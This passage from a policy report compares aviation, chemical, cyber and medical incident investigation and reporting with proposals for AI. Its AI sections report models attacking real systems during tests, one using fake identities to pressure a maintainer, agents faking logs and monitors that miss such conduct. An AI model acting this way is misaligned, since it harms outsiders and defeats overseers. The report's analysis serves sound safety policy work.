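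Wyden was mostly concerned about SolarWinds, an attack that the board never reviewed even though the president had ordered it to. DHS said that others had already studied the attack closely and that Log4j was more pressing. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, at first found that the board had not fulfilled its mandate. After DHS objected, the office changed its finding to "fully implemented". In place of the board's review, it accepted a secret White House review that it had not seen and the Log4j report, which mentions SolarWinds once outside the footnotes.

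ProPublica later revealed that Microsoft had known about the flaw used in the SolarWinds attack and had refused to fix it. Wyden argued that real oversight might have prevented the 2023 intrusion. DHS replied that the two attacks were quite different and that a SolarWinds review would not necessarily have uncovered the later gaps. The technical faults did differ, but the 2024 report put much of the blame on Microsoft's culture, which a proper SolarWinds review in 2022, in place of the Log4j one, could have uncovered. It is unclear whether Microsoft would have changed in time.

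### The end of the cyber board

On January 20, 2025, the first day of Trump's second term, the acting head of DHS ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, citing a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". The dismissals ended the CSRB's investigation into how Chinese hackers had broken into nine US telecommunications companies in a campaign known as Salt Typhoon.

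Nothing has replaced the board. In May 2025 four Democratic senators asked DHS to bring it back. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who now chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, wanted a review of its structure first because of the conflicts of interest. Within six days in November 2026, failures hit Microsoft's email service, the FAA's air traffic network, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency. Hanson (2026) reported in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* that the board's seats were still empty. The institutions largely investigated themselves. The FAA, for example, worked with the contractor that had been installing a router at one of the suspected sites.

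The bipartisan proposal from November and a September bill from Senator Ed Markey would each create a successor that also covers AI. Markey's would be an independent board with subpoena power. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them by January 3, 2027.

### Who could act on the findings

In aviation, recommendations have an obvious recipient, because the FAA must consider what the NTSB sends it. But the FAA may not act on a recommendation even when it has the power to, as the long wait for ADS-B In shows.

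The CSB can address its recommendations to regulators, though they have been slow to use their powers. The CSRB lacked even that option, because no agency regulates the security of software or cloud services the way the FAA regulates aircraft. Its 25 recommendations after the Microsoft intrusion went to Microsoft, other cloud companies, standards bodies and several parts of the government. CISA, the cybersecurity agency that housed the board, advertised its "direct path" to the homeland security secretary and the president. That access is useful for changing what federal agencies do, but neither official could simply order a software company to redesign its login system.

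The government had power as a customer. Four of the recommendations concerned FedRAMP, the programme that assesses cloud services for federal use, and another was to write incident reporting into contracts. The board also wanted CISA to check every year which security practices the big cloud companies followed and to publish the results, including any refusal to answer. Measures like these could influence Microsoft, which sells to the government and has a reputation to protect, but they could do much less about Log4j, where the fix depended on many separate organisations installing an update.

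Herr suggested that Congress pick the two or three agencies that matter most and require them to respond to the CSRB's reports. The CSB already has a similar arrangement with the EPA and OSHA. Judging by the remote isolation case, this would help but wouldn't fully solve the problem.

### Whether a better design would have helped

DHS wanted a stronger board. Its 2023 proposal, *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board*, would have made the CSRB permanent, given it staff and let it open a review by a two-thirds vote. Only federal members could have voted on subpoenas, which would have needed approval from two-thirds of those voting. Regulators could not have used information a company volunteered to act against it, but this protection did not cover subpoenaed material, so companies would have had a reason to cooperate early. By mid-2024, nobody in Congress had introduced the bill.

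The technology industry was wary of subpoenas, which Miller said would make CISA's relationship with companies more adversarial. Subpoenas also would not have solved the main puzzle in the Microsoft case, because the company cooperated fully, by the board's own account, and the relevant logs were never kept. The power to choose its own cases would probably have mattered more, since the board could then have reviewed SolarWinds over the department's objections. But under the draft, the secretary would still have appointed every member.

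Silvers defended the volunteer model as cheap and quick, saying a new agency would be very expensive, take years to build and compete for scarce experts. The CSB did take years to build, but it costs only $14 million a year, which is very little for the federal government, though cyber investigators may well cost more than chemical ones. The CSB's basis in law has also protected it, because presidents can propose to close it but Congress has to agree to end its funding. The CSRB lost all its members through a single memo.

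A better design would have made the cyber board more independent and harder to abolish, but it would not have created a regulator to enforce the board's findings or changed the attackers' aims. Mid-air collisions are accidents, whereas the hackers behind the Microsoft intrusion wanted to get back in. Almost as soon as Microsoft cancelled the stolen key, it saw them using fake messages to try to get into the same mailboxes.

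## An accident investigator for AI

The idea of an NTSB for algorithms dates back to at least 2016, when the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman called in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* for independent oversight of important algorithms at three stages. Reviewers would examine plans before a system was built, inspectors would monitor it in use, and a board modelled on the NTSB would study its failures. In July 2021 Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, published *AI Accidents: An Emerging Threat*. They wanted the US government to help companies share information about accidents and near-misses, fund safety research, develop standards and testing, and work with other countries. Senator Markey's bill of September 2026 would go further on evidence by letting its board subpoena records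 that a company preferred to withhold.

### What the proposals assume

These proposals leave much of the argument from precedent unstated. Shneiderman's reviews of past failures depend on those failures having clear causes, since there is little point in studying a failure nobody can explain. His subject also involves many actors, because "algorithms" covers everything from loan decisions to flight control.

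Arnold and Toner say more about causes. They distinguish systems that meet unfamiliar inputs, systems that pursue something subtly different from what their designers meant, and systems that operators cannot properly monitor or control. They concede that many fixes do not exist yet when they ask for safety research, and they touch on shared interest when they discuss international cooperation. But none of their recommendations would let anyone order a remedy. A subpoena would not either, because it only helps investigators find a cause.

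In 2023, OODA Loop's *Is it Time for an “AI NTSB”?*, a commentary for business readers, proposed that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms from AI, could grow into a private, self-governing review board. Its main argument is about timing. The first call for a "cyber NTSB" came in 1991 and had no result for 30 years, but the government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board within a year of a 2021 workshop on the idea. The database's founders cite aviation as a successful precedent, saying that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. The commentary expects a growing collection of accidents to lead to standards and perhaps laws, but it doesn't address who would enforce them. A catalogue that relies on submitted reports also has no right to see a company's logs.

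To justify an AI investigator, all of these claims have to hold:

1. AI accidents are discrete events.
2. Evidence of them survives.
3. Investigators can find the cause.
4. The same cause is present in other systems, so that others can learn from it.
5. A fix exists, and someone can order it.

Some AI accidents are discrete events, like plane crashes, but others have no clear time or place. The database's additions for April 2023 included a Tesla crash and a Facebook advertising algorithm that limited the reach of political campaigns. An investigator could take only the discrete cases and leave the rest to regulators or researchers, but it would then ignore harms that build up slowly.

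Evidence of an AI incident often survives better than evidence of a plane crash, at least when a company runs the model on its own servers. The harder part is noticing the incident, which can be much less obvious than a crash. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during hacking tests that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did, but had missed a batch. In August it found a fourth incident in that batch, dating from January. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

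### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB investigated much as it would a plane crash, and published its conclusions in November 2019.

The car's logs let investigators time the failure to a fraction of a second. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her alternately as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the label changed it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict in time that she was moving into the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected that a collision was imminent, but to avoid false alarms Uber had programmed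 it to wait one second before taking emergency action. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the software was driving. Video from inside the car showed the operator looking down at a phone.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and criticised Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its operators. Most of its findings concerned decisions that people had made and could reverse. Uber had removed the delay and kept the Volvo's braking switched on when it returned to public roads in December 2018, nearly a year before the NTSB published its conclusions.

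Conventional methods worked even though the car relied on machine learning, partly because the investigators did not have to explain why the learned part of the software mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle. They could end their explanation at the rules that engineers had written around it. This is harder with a language model working alone on a long task, because much less of what it does follows from rules that anyone wrote.

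### The UK testing incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was measuring how well seven models could break into a simulated computer network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Nine of those runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious one, the model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

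The institute's first report, in August, identified several contributing causes. The task was very hard, and a mistake in the instructions sometimes made it look impossible to solve within the rules. Nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone, and nobody was watching the runs as they happened. But the mistake could not be the whole explanation, because the model behaved the same way in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

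The remaining question was whether Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake. In its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, it had described the maintainer as a character planted in the exercise. If the mistake was honest, missing information had caused it, and the remedy was to supply that information.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During a long task, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator answering its commands so that nothing reached the internet. They ran this test 25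 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16. Separately, they asked the model direct questions about what it was doing.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in every run. Correcting the supposed mistake changed the model's answers but not its conduct, so the mistake was probably not the main cause.

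The model also gave poor reasons for doubting that the maintainer was real. It cited the maintainer's use of AI coding tools, which is common among programmers, and sometimes the clock showing 2026, which was the correct year. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid reason, all pointing to the maintainer being simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task.

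In a further test, the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack to the 16 clarifications. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The researchers understandably stress those three, but an accident investigator should be just as interested in the other 22. Information about harm had made no difference, while a plain prohibition stopped most of the attacks. This suggests that the missing instruction was one of the causes, and it is easy to fix.

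The replay was not an exact copy of the original run, because the researchers had removed misleading words such as "persona" from every version of the summary, including the one with no clarifications. They also counted preparing an attack as continuing it. They relied heavily on the model's chain of thought and its answers to questions, which may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

### Anthropic's search for a root cause

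Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared the same day as AISI's findings and covered the same nine runs. The company judged the conduct severe, as Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*.

Anthropic had already investigated the causes of such behaviour in a September assessment of its own four incidents. For one involving Mythos 5, it used much the same method, re-running the model from chosen points with the evidence edited. Making the internet look more real had little effect on the attack, and the model stopped only when given unambiguous proof. Anthropic also showed individual pieces of evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5 without the preceding work, and they were much more likely to recognise a real system. So the evidence was clear enough, but something about being in the middle of the task seems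 to have distorted how the model read it.

This result overturned the company's earlier account. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September the company admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

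Anthropic then reviewed its training data and past models and found no definitive root cause. Biased reasoning appeared in training runs but did not become more common as training went on. That counts against AISI's suspicion that training had rewarded it, though not decisively, since the biased reasoning could have developed at an earlier stage.

This case suggests that subpoena power may not solve the problem of causation. AISI said it lacked the training details it needed to test its hypothesis. A board with subpoena power could have demanded them, but Anthropic already had those details and still could not explain the behaviour. Investigators in the Microsoft case were missing the crucial logs, whereas here the records existed but nobody knew how to determine the cause from them.

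Neither investigator was independent, since AISI had designed the test that went wrong and Anthropic had built the model. Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation to avoid this kind of arrangement. Both organisations have since agreed to give transcripts to METR, an independent evaluator, for its own review. Anthropic's agreement also lets its employees share confidential information with METR, initially for eight weeks. This is the nearest thing so far to an outside accident investigation, and it depends on the consent of both organisations.

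### Running it again

Supporters of an AI investigator can reasonably reply that anyone with the model and the records can repeat an AI run as often as their budget allows, which investigators can't do with an aircraft accident. AISI ran its replay 225 times for each of ten models. It published the results less than three months after the incident, whereas the NTSB aims for 12 to 24 months.

Re-running an incident can also correct a false impression left by a single run. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model broke into outside systems and stopped after identifying them as real. When Anthropic re-ran the incident from earlier points, the model kept attacking in most runs, so its restraint may have been luck. Someone who read only the original transcript could have concluded that the model behaves well once it has the facts. An air accident investigator has no way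 to check how often a pilot who made the right decision would make it in the same situation.

Rerunning a finished model can show which circumstances change its behaviour, but not how the model came to behave that way. To learn that, investigators would have to repeat the training with one part of it changed, which for a frontier model costs vastly more than repeating a run. Anthropic did some of this on a smaller scale and found that adding more alignment training, which is intended to make a model act as people want, reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Investigators may therefore find a partial remedy before the cause, as the FAA did when it limited the Electra's speed.

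Investigators also have to rerun a dangerous incident in a simulation, because repeating it on the real internet would repeat the attack. The AI might detect the simulation and behave differently, a problem that crash investigators don't face when they test a valve on a bench.

### Whether other models share the fault

Copies of the same model are more alike than any two aircraft, so a fault in one copy is present in all of them. Faults vary more between different models. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges and tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI on them. Six tried at least once to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and the others in 8 per cent or fewer.

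The same conduct clearly recurs across models, but its cause may differ. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but wrongly treated an attack on it as authorised. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 had a different problem, since information about who would be harmed barely affected its behaviour. An investigator who studied only Opus 4.7 might recommend clearer statements of what is authorised, which could help much less with other models. The NTSB had an easier job with the 737 rudder because it could trace the same part from one aircraft to the next.

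### What a developer can repair

AISI could at least fix its own tests. It paused its riskiest hacking evaluations, tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designed the tasks. By October 1 it was able to resume most of its work, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic also believes that its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. These fixes work for a testing laboratory whatever is wrong with the model, but they are less useful to a customer who bought the model to do work on the internet.

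Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the kind of behaviour seen in its incidents. But a separate monitor that reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led it to treat the target as simulated.

If the fault is in the model, the quickest repair is to restore an earlier version. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it had become sycophantic, flattering them and endorsing bad ideas. Three days after completing the update, OpenAI began a reversal that took about a day. The following month, the company blamed a combination of changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had not tested specifically for sycophancy before release, although some testers had felt something was slightly off.

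Rollback worked because the fault was new, users noticed it quickly and OpenAI still had an acceptable older version. Those conditions hold less well for Mythos 5. The older Claude Opus 4.8 tried to deliver malicious code in only 8 per cent of AISI's simulated runs, but when it did not, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles. It may have been safer largely because it was less capable, and customers would lose the newer model's added capability in a rollback.

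Withdrawing a model altogether is even more disruptive. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that it restored the old model for paying customers within days. A regulator that withdrew a model without replacing it could expect a much angrier response.

### Checking that a repair worked

The remaining option is to retrain the model or release a better-trained successor. In AISI's tests, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 attempted to deliver malicious code in 1 per cent of runs or fewer, against 60 per cent for Mythos 5. But they were also much more likely to write that they might be in a test of their alignment, which Mythos 5 did in only 2 per cent of runs. AISI therefore could not tell how much of the improvement came from better training and how much from recognising the test.

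Anthropic gives more of the credit to training, a disagreement that XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) highlights. Anthropic has some evidence for its view, including its finding that additional alignment training reduces biased reasoning. But its own replication produced less favourable results. On a hacking task with no permitted solution, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30 per cent of runs, against about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. Both tests suggest an improvement, but their estimates of how much of the problem remains differ widely.

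A model that recognises a test of its conduct may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or it may behave worse if it concludes that its surroundings are fake and the harm is imaginary. In 89 per cent of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32 per cent attack rate is hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has identified the simulation, because Mythos 5 described real people as simulated too.

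More realistic tests would help, as would close monitoring after release, when the model deals with real people and systems. But relying on monitoring means releasing the model to the public before knowing whether the repair worked, whereas an aircraft manufacturer can test a redesigned part before passengers fly with it.

### Who could order the repair

After the UK incident, AISI corrected its own tests and Anthropic chose to investigate, so nobody had to order either to act. A less cooperative company might not act without an order, and the chemical and cyber boards show that an investigator can do little when nobody enforces its recommendations.

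Some of the technology needed for enforcement already exists. Ansari assessed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling models in use and found that companies already use the underlying technology for 15 of them commercially. Their readiness assumes that the company cooperates and that users have limited skill. None of the 20 was adequate against a capable state running its own model.

Open-weight models are even harder to repair. Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards by training it further. A regulator could order hosting platforms to stop offering a faulty model or add their own controls, but it could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

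## Confidential incident reporting in aviation, medicine and AI

Accident investigators usually get involved only after an accident, but most of what goes wrong in aviation hurts nobody. The only witnesses may be crew members who broke a rule and are reluctant to report it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) gives them a reason to do so, and several AI proposals use it as a model.

### How the aviation scheme works

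In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles Airport hit a mountain because its crew had misunderstood an instruction. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain, but had warned only their own company's pilots. The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, and NASA began running it in April 1976.

The FAA chose NASA because NASA does not punish pilots. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, it received 106,087 reports in 2023, or about 408 per working day. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, put the average for 2025 at about 11,000 a month. Airline and air taxi pilots file around half of the reports. Each one goes through several steps:

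1. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and they may telephone the reporter to clear up a detail.
2. If the report describes a hazard, they send an alert, without names, to whoever can deal with it, such as an airport or the FAA.
3. NASA removes anything that could identify the people involved. It returns the strip bearing the reporter's name, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy.
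4. It adds the most useful reports to a public database and destroys the originals.

NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts from 2.3 million reports, about one for every 280. It can't order anyone to fix the problems it flags, most of which are small. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could misread in bad weather. After another, the FAA found that pilots' and controllers' charts showed different directions for a holding pattern, and arranged a correction.

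The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out two protections for reporters. The FAA will not ask NASA who filed a report, and it will not use the report to punish anyone. These protections do not cover reports of crimes or accidents, which NASA passes on to the authorities with the names attached.

The other protection applies when the FAA learns of a violation in some other way. It may still make a formal finding that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

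- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of the rules in the previous five years.
- The person reported it to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip proves that the pilot met the last condition. A pilot who makes a mistake can therefore get some protection from penalties by filling in a form, which probably explains many of the reports.

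NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) concedes that no one can say how many accidents the scheme has prevented. Collected data can also go unused, as when alerts went unexamined before the 2025 Washington collision.

Aviation also has mandatory and public reporting. Confidential reporting hides the reporter's identity from people who could punish them. Mandatory reporting requires someone to tell an authority what happened, as airlines must when they notify the NTSB of accidents. Public reporting lets everyone else find out, as anyone can by searching NASA's database. A scheme can combine these features, but a design that encourages worried pilots to admit mistakes may be useless for holding an airline to account.

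### What happened when medicine copied it

The US Institute of Medicine's 1999 report *To Err Is Human* estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year. It recommended a mandatory reporting system for deaths and serious injuries, and separate systems for lesser errors that would be confidential and voluntary.

Congress provided for confidential reporting in medicine in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Hospitals can send reports to specialist bodies called patient safety organisations, and people suing a hospital generally cannot obtain those reports, though they can still obtain the patient's medical records. The act protects the institution as well as its staff, which makes it a closer model for an AI company than ASRS.

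Hospitals were somewhat slow to use the act's protection. In 2019 the inspector general of the US health department found that 59 per cent of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. The protection also has gaps. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled that hospitals could not use the act to withhold incident reports that state law already required. An AI company might face the same difficulty if it had to report an incident under one law and wanted to keep the report privileged under another.

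The inspector general had already examined how much harm hospitals' own systems captured, in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). Doctors reviewed the records of a sample of Medicare patients discharged in October 2008 and identified events in which care had harmed a patient. The investigators then asked the hospitals whether staff had reported these events. Every hospital had a reporting system, but staff had reported only about 14 per cent of the events.

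Administrators said that staff had not considered 62 per cent of the events reportable. Another 25 per cent were of a kind that staff usually reported but hadn't this time. Fear of punishment may have played a part, but a promise of immunity does little to make staff report events they don't recognise as reportable. Of 40 reported events, hospitals investigated 28 and changed their policies after five.

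England's National Reporting and Learning System, launched in 2003, was collecting about two million reports a year by the late 2010s, roughly 20 times as many as NASA received. Carl Macrae, a researcher who has studied safety in both aviation and health care, argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that health care had copied aviation's collection of reports but neglected the investigation that makes collecting them worthwhile. He also objected to treating the number of reports as a measure of safety, since a rising number may mean that care is getting worse or that staff are more willing to report. England closed the system in 2024 after introducing a replacement.

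AI companies could easily repeat England's mistake, because software can flag suspicious behaviour in huge numbers of transcripts. A regulator would learn more from a good account of Anthropic's four break-ins than from a million such flags.

### Reporting schemes for AI

Proposals that cite aviation as a model for AI incident reporting can differ on whether reporting should be voluntary. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto et al., 2024), published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a voluntary national hub modelled partly on the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Companies, researchers and members of the public could report to the hub while revealing their identity only to its staff. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) also draws on aviation, along with nuclear power and the life sciences, but would make reporting a legal duty.

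The best-known existing schemes are public. Croxton and colleagues point out that the AI Incident Database and a similar monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) mostly collect incidents that the media have already covered. This helps people hold companies to account, but it can't reveal much that journalists have missed. In 2025 the OECD also published a common reporting framework that lists 29 details to record about an incident, seven of them essential, but others have to collect that information.

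The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This improves on United's response in 1974, when it warned only its own pilots, but outsiders still have to trust the members to act on what they learn.

| Scheme | Who reports | Who sees the reports | Deadline | Status in late 2026 |
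|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, voluntarily | Everyone | None | Operating |
| OECD framework | Whoever adopts it | Depends on the adopter | None | Published, with no duty to use it |
| Federation of American Scientists' hub | Anyone, voluntarily | Government, with less detail for the public | None | Proposal |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies, by agreement | Other members | No public deadline | Operating |
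| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National authorities, which notify the European Commission | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the widest-reaching cases | Applies since August 2026, but the main high-risk rules do not yet |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | State emergency office, governor and legislators | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | In force since January 2026 |
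| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | An office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

The three laws require incident reports but do not make them public. California exempts the reports from public records requests, and officials may redact even the versions they share with legislators and the governor, as CalMatters (2025) reported. California knows which company filed a report and keeps the report confidential from the public, whereas in aviation NASA keeps the pilot's identity confidential from the regulator.

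Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to investigate serious incidents. To preserve evidence, a provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. The authorities then have seven days to take appropriate measures.

Article 73 may have little to apply to for now. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), in July 2026 the EU postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover. The delay covers the first three sections of the act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 is outside that chapter, so its start date did not move, but the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Article 55 separately requires developers of the most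 capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

### The incident that California's law missed

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) shows how the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents could fall below California's reporting threshold. California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" by the same four categories. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

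OpenAI had been testing whether its models could hack, so the test was arguably not designed to provoke deception. In July it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, told legislators on August 10 that the incident did not meet the threshold. Later that month outside investigators published evidence that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. This evidence strengthens the case that the agents were deceptive, though the hack may still not show enough catastrophic risk to qualify.

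The sequence supports Arnold and Llerena's main complaint about the law. A company's duty to report depends on whether an incident involved deception, but the company often can't tell until someone has investigated. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected events, dangerous capabilities and security failures even when nobody has been hurt.

A report under these laws also contains very little information. In New York it must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. An official would not learn from this how secure the test environment was or how long the company took to notice the breach.

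At the same August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. That month OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, which revive parts of a stricter bill he vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

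### Seeing, naming and fixing a fault

ASRS works partly because pilots are on board when something goes wrong and usually notice it. An AI developer may not notice, as Anthropic's late discovery of its models' break-ins showed. But people sometimes see early signs. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May 2026, about two months before the public heard of the Hugging Face breach. An engineer worried in May could have reported the activity through a confidential channel, if one had existed and the engineer had trusted it.

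Pilots and controllers also share a vocabulary for incidents, such as "altitude deviation", and NASA's analysts code reports using standard categories. AI still had no agreed definition of an "incident" in July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which counts both actual harms and near-misses. Agreement may take a long time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there is still no settled definition of the ones that companies must report.

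A precise definition of an incident matters most for mandatory schemes, because a company needs to know when it is breaking the law. A voluntary scheme can accept reports of anything that seems worrying and have experts assess them, as NASA does. The OECD's definitions, which Croxton and colleagues would adopt at first, cover events that caused harm and hazards that plausibly could, and are probably good enough for a voluntary scheme. The hospital figures are a reason for caution, though, because most of the events that staff failed to report were ones they did not recognise as incidents.

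Croxton and colleagues suggest sending reports to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards and, like NASA, has no power to punish companies. They estimate the cost at $10 million to $25 million a year. But they would also let NIST staff share incidents with the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, while taking steps to limit retribution. NASA's promise of confidentiality is much firmer, and the FAA says that NASA has never breached it.

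Even a trustworthy recipient could struggle to keep an AI incident report anonymous. NASA receives more than 100,000 aviation reports a year, so an airline crew is hard to identify once the names are removed. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, which makes the field easier to regulate, but their employees, rivals and regulators could often guess whose model had done something unusual. Summaries that combine reports from several companies would hide the source better but would leave out details that others could learn from.

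Reports also need to reach someone who can act on them. NASA can send an alert about a confusing sign to the airport that owns it. An AI hub could similarly alert other laboratories to a flaw in a testing environment or software component, and they could check for it the same day. If the fault is in a model's behaviour, the developer may not know how to remove it, and no US regulator has the FAA's power to make every company try. California sends its reports to an emergency office, but New York's new office will be able to write rules.

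### Who the pilot is

A person who reports to ASRS may have broken a rule and could lose their licence. The most similar person in an AI company is an engineer or safety tester, but no agency licenses AI engineers, so none can waive a suspension. An engineer is more likely to fear being fired, or being sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and a government can reduce those risks only by restricting what employers may do.

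SB 53's whistleblower protections mainly cover employees who work on the most serious risks. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that someone outside that group may still be protected when they report that their employer has broken the law, including SB 53's own reporting rules. But an employer breaks no reporting rule by failing to report an incident that falls below the threshold, as the state says the Hugging Face breach did.

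In most AI proposals, the company files the report, and its concerns are different. They may include lawsuits from people its model harmed, investigations by prosecutors, lost customers and stricter laws. After OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, California's attorney general opened an investigation and members of Congress demanded records. An agency that receives reports can promise to keep them confidential, but it can't waive someone else's legal claim.

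Aviation's separate scheme for companies would be a better precedent here. An airline or manufacturer that promptly discloses its own violation can receive a letter of correction from the FAA instead of a fine. It must also agree to a comprehensive fix, and the FAA can reopen the case if the company does not complete it satisfactorily. These terms are much more demanding than those NASA offers pilots, because the company gives up its anonymity and accepts supervision of the fix.

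The government has less to offer AI companies than pilots in return for incident reports. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude has broken a rule, so the FAA can offer to waive the penalty. SB 53 lets the state fine a company for failing to report a critical safety incident, but it sets no penalty for the incident itself. A company that doesn't report a borderline incident therefore risks a fine only if someone finds out and decides it met the reporting threshold, whereas reporting it may attract lawsuits and unwelcome attention.

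### Separating reports from liability

The legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis argues for separating AI incident reporting from liability, as aviation does. The purpose is to encourage candour. If a company expects its report to be used against it in court, its lawyers will draft the report and will probably leave out the tentative guesses about cause that other developers most need.

European aviation law combines such protection with a duty to report. A 2014 regulation requires airlines and their staff to report certain events, but governments generally may not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach that they know about only from the report. The protection does not cover deliberate misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law still applies.

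One reply is that the American precedent supports less protection than an AI company might hope for. ASRS excludes accidents, so it is no precedent for shielding a company after someone has been hurt. Its penalty waiver covers only the regulator's sanctions and does not stop a passenger from suing.

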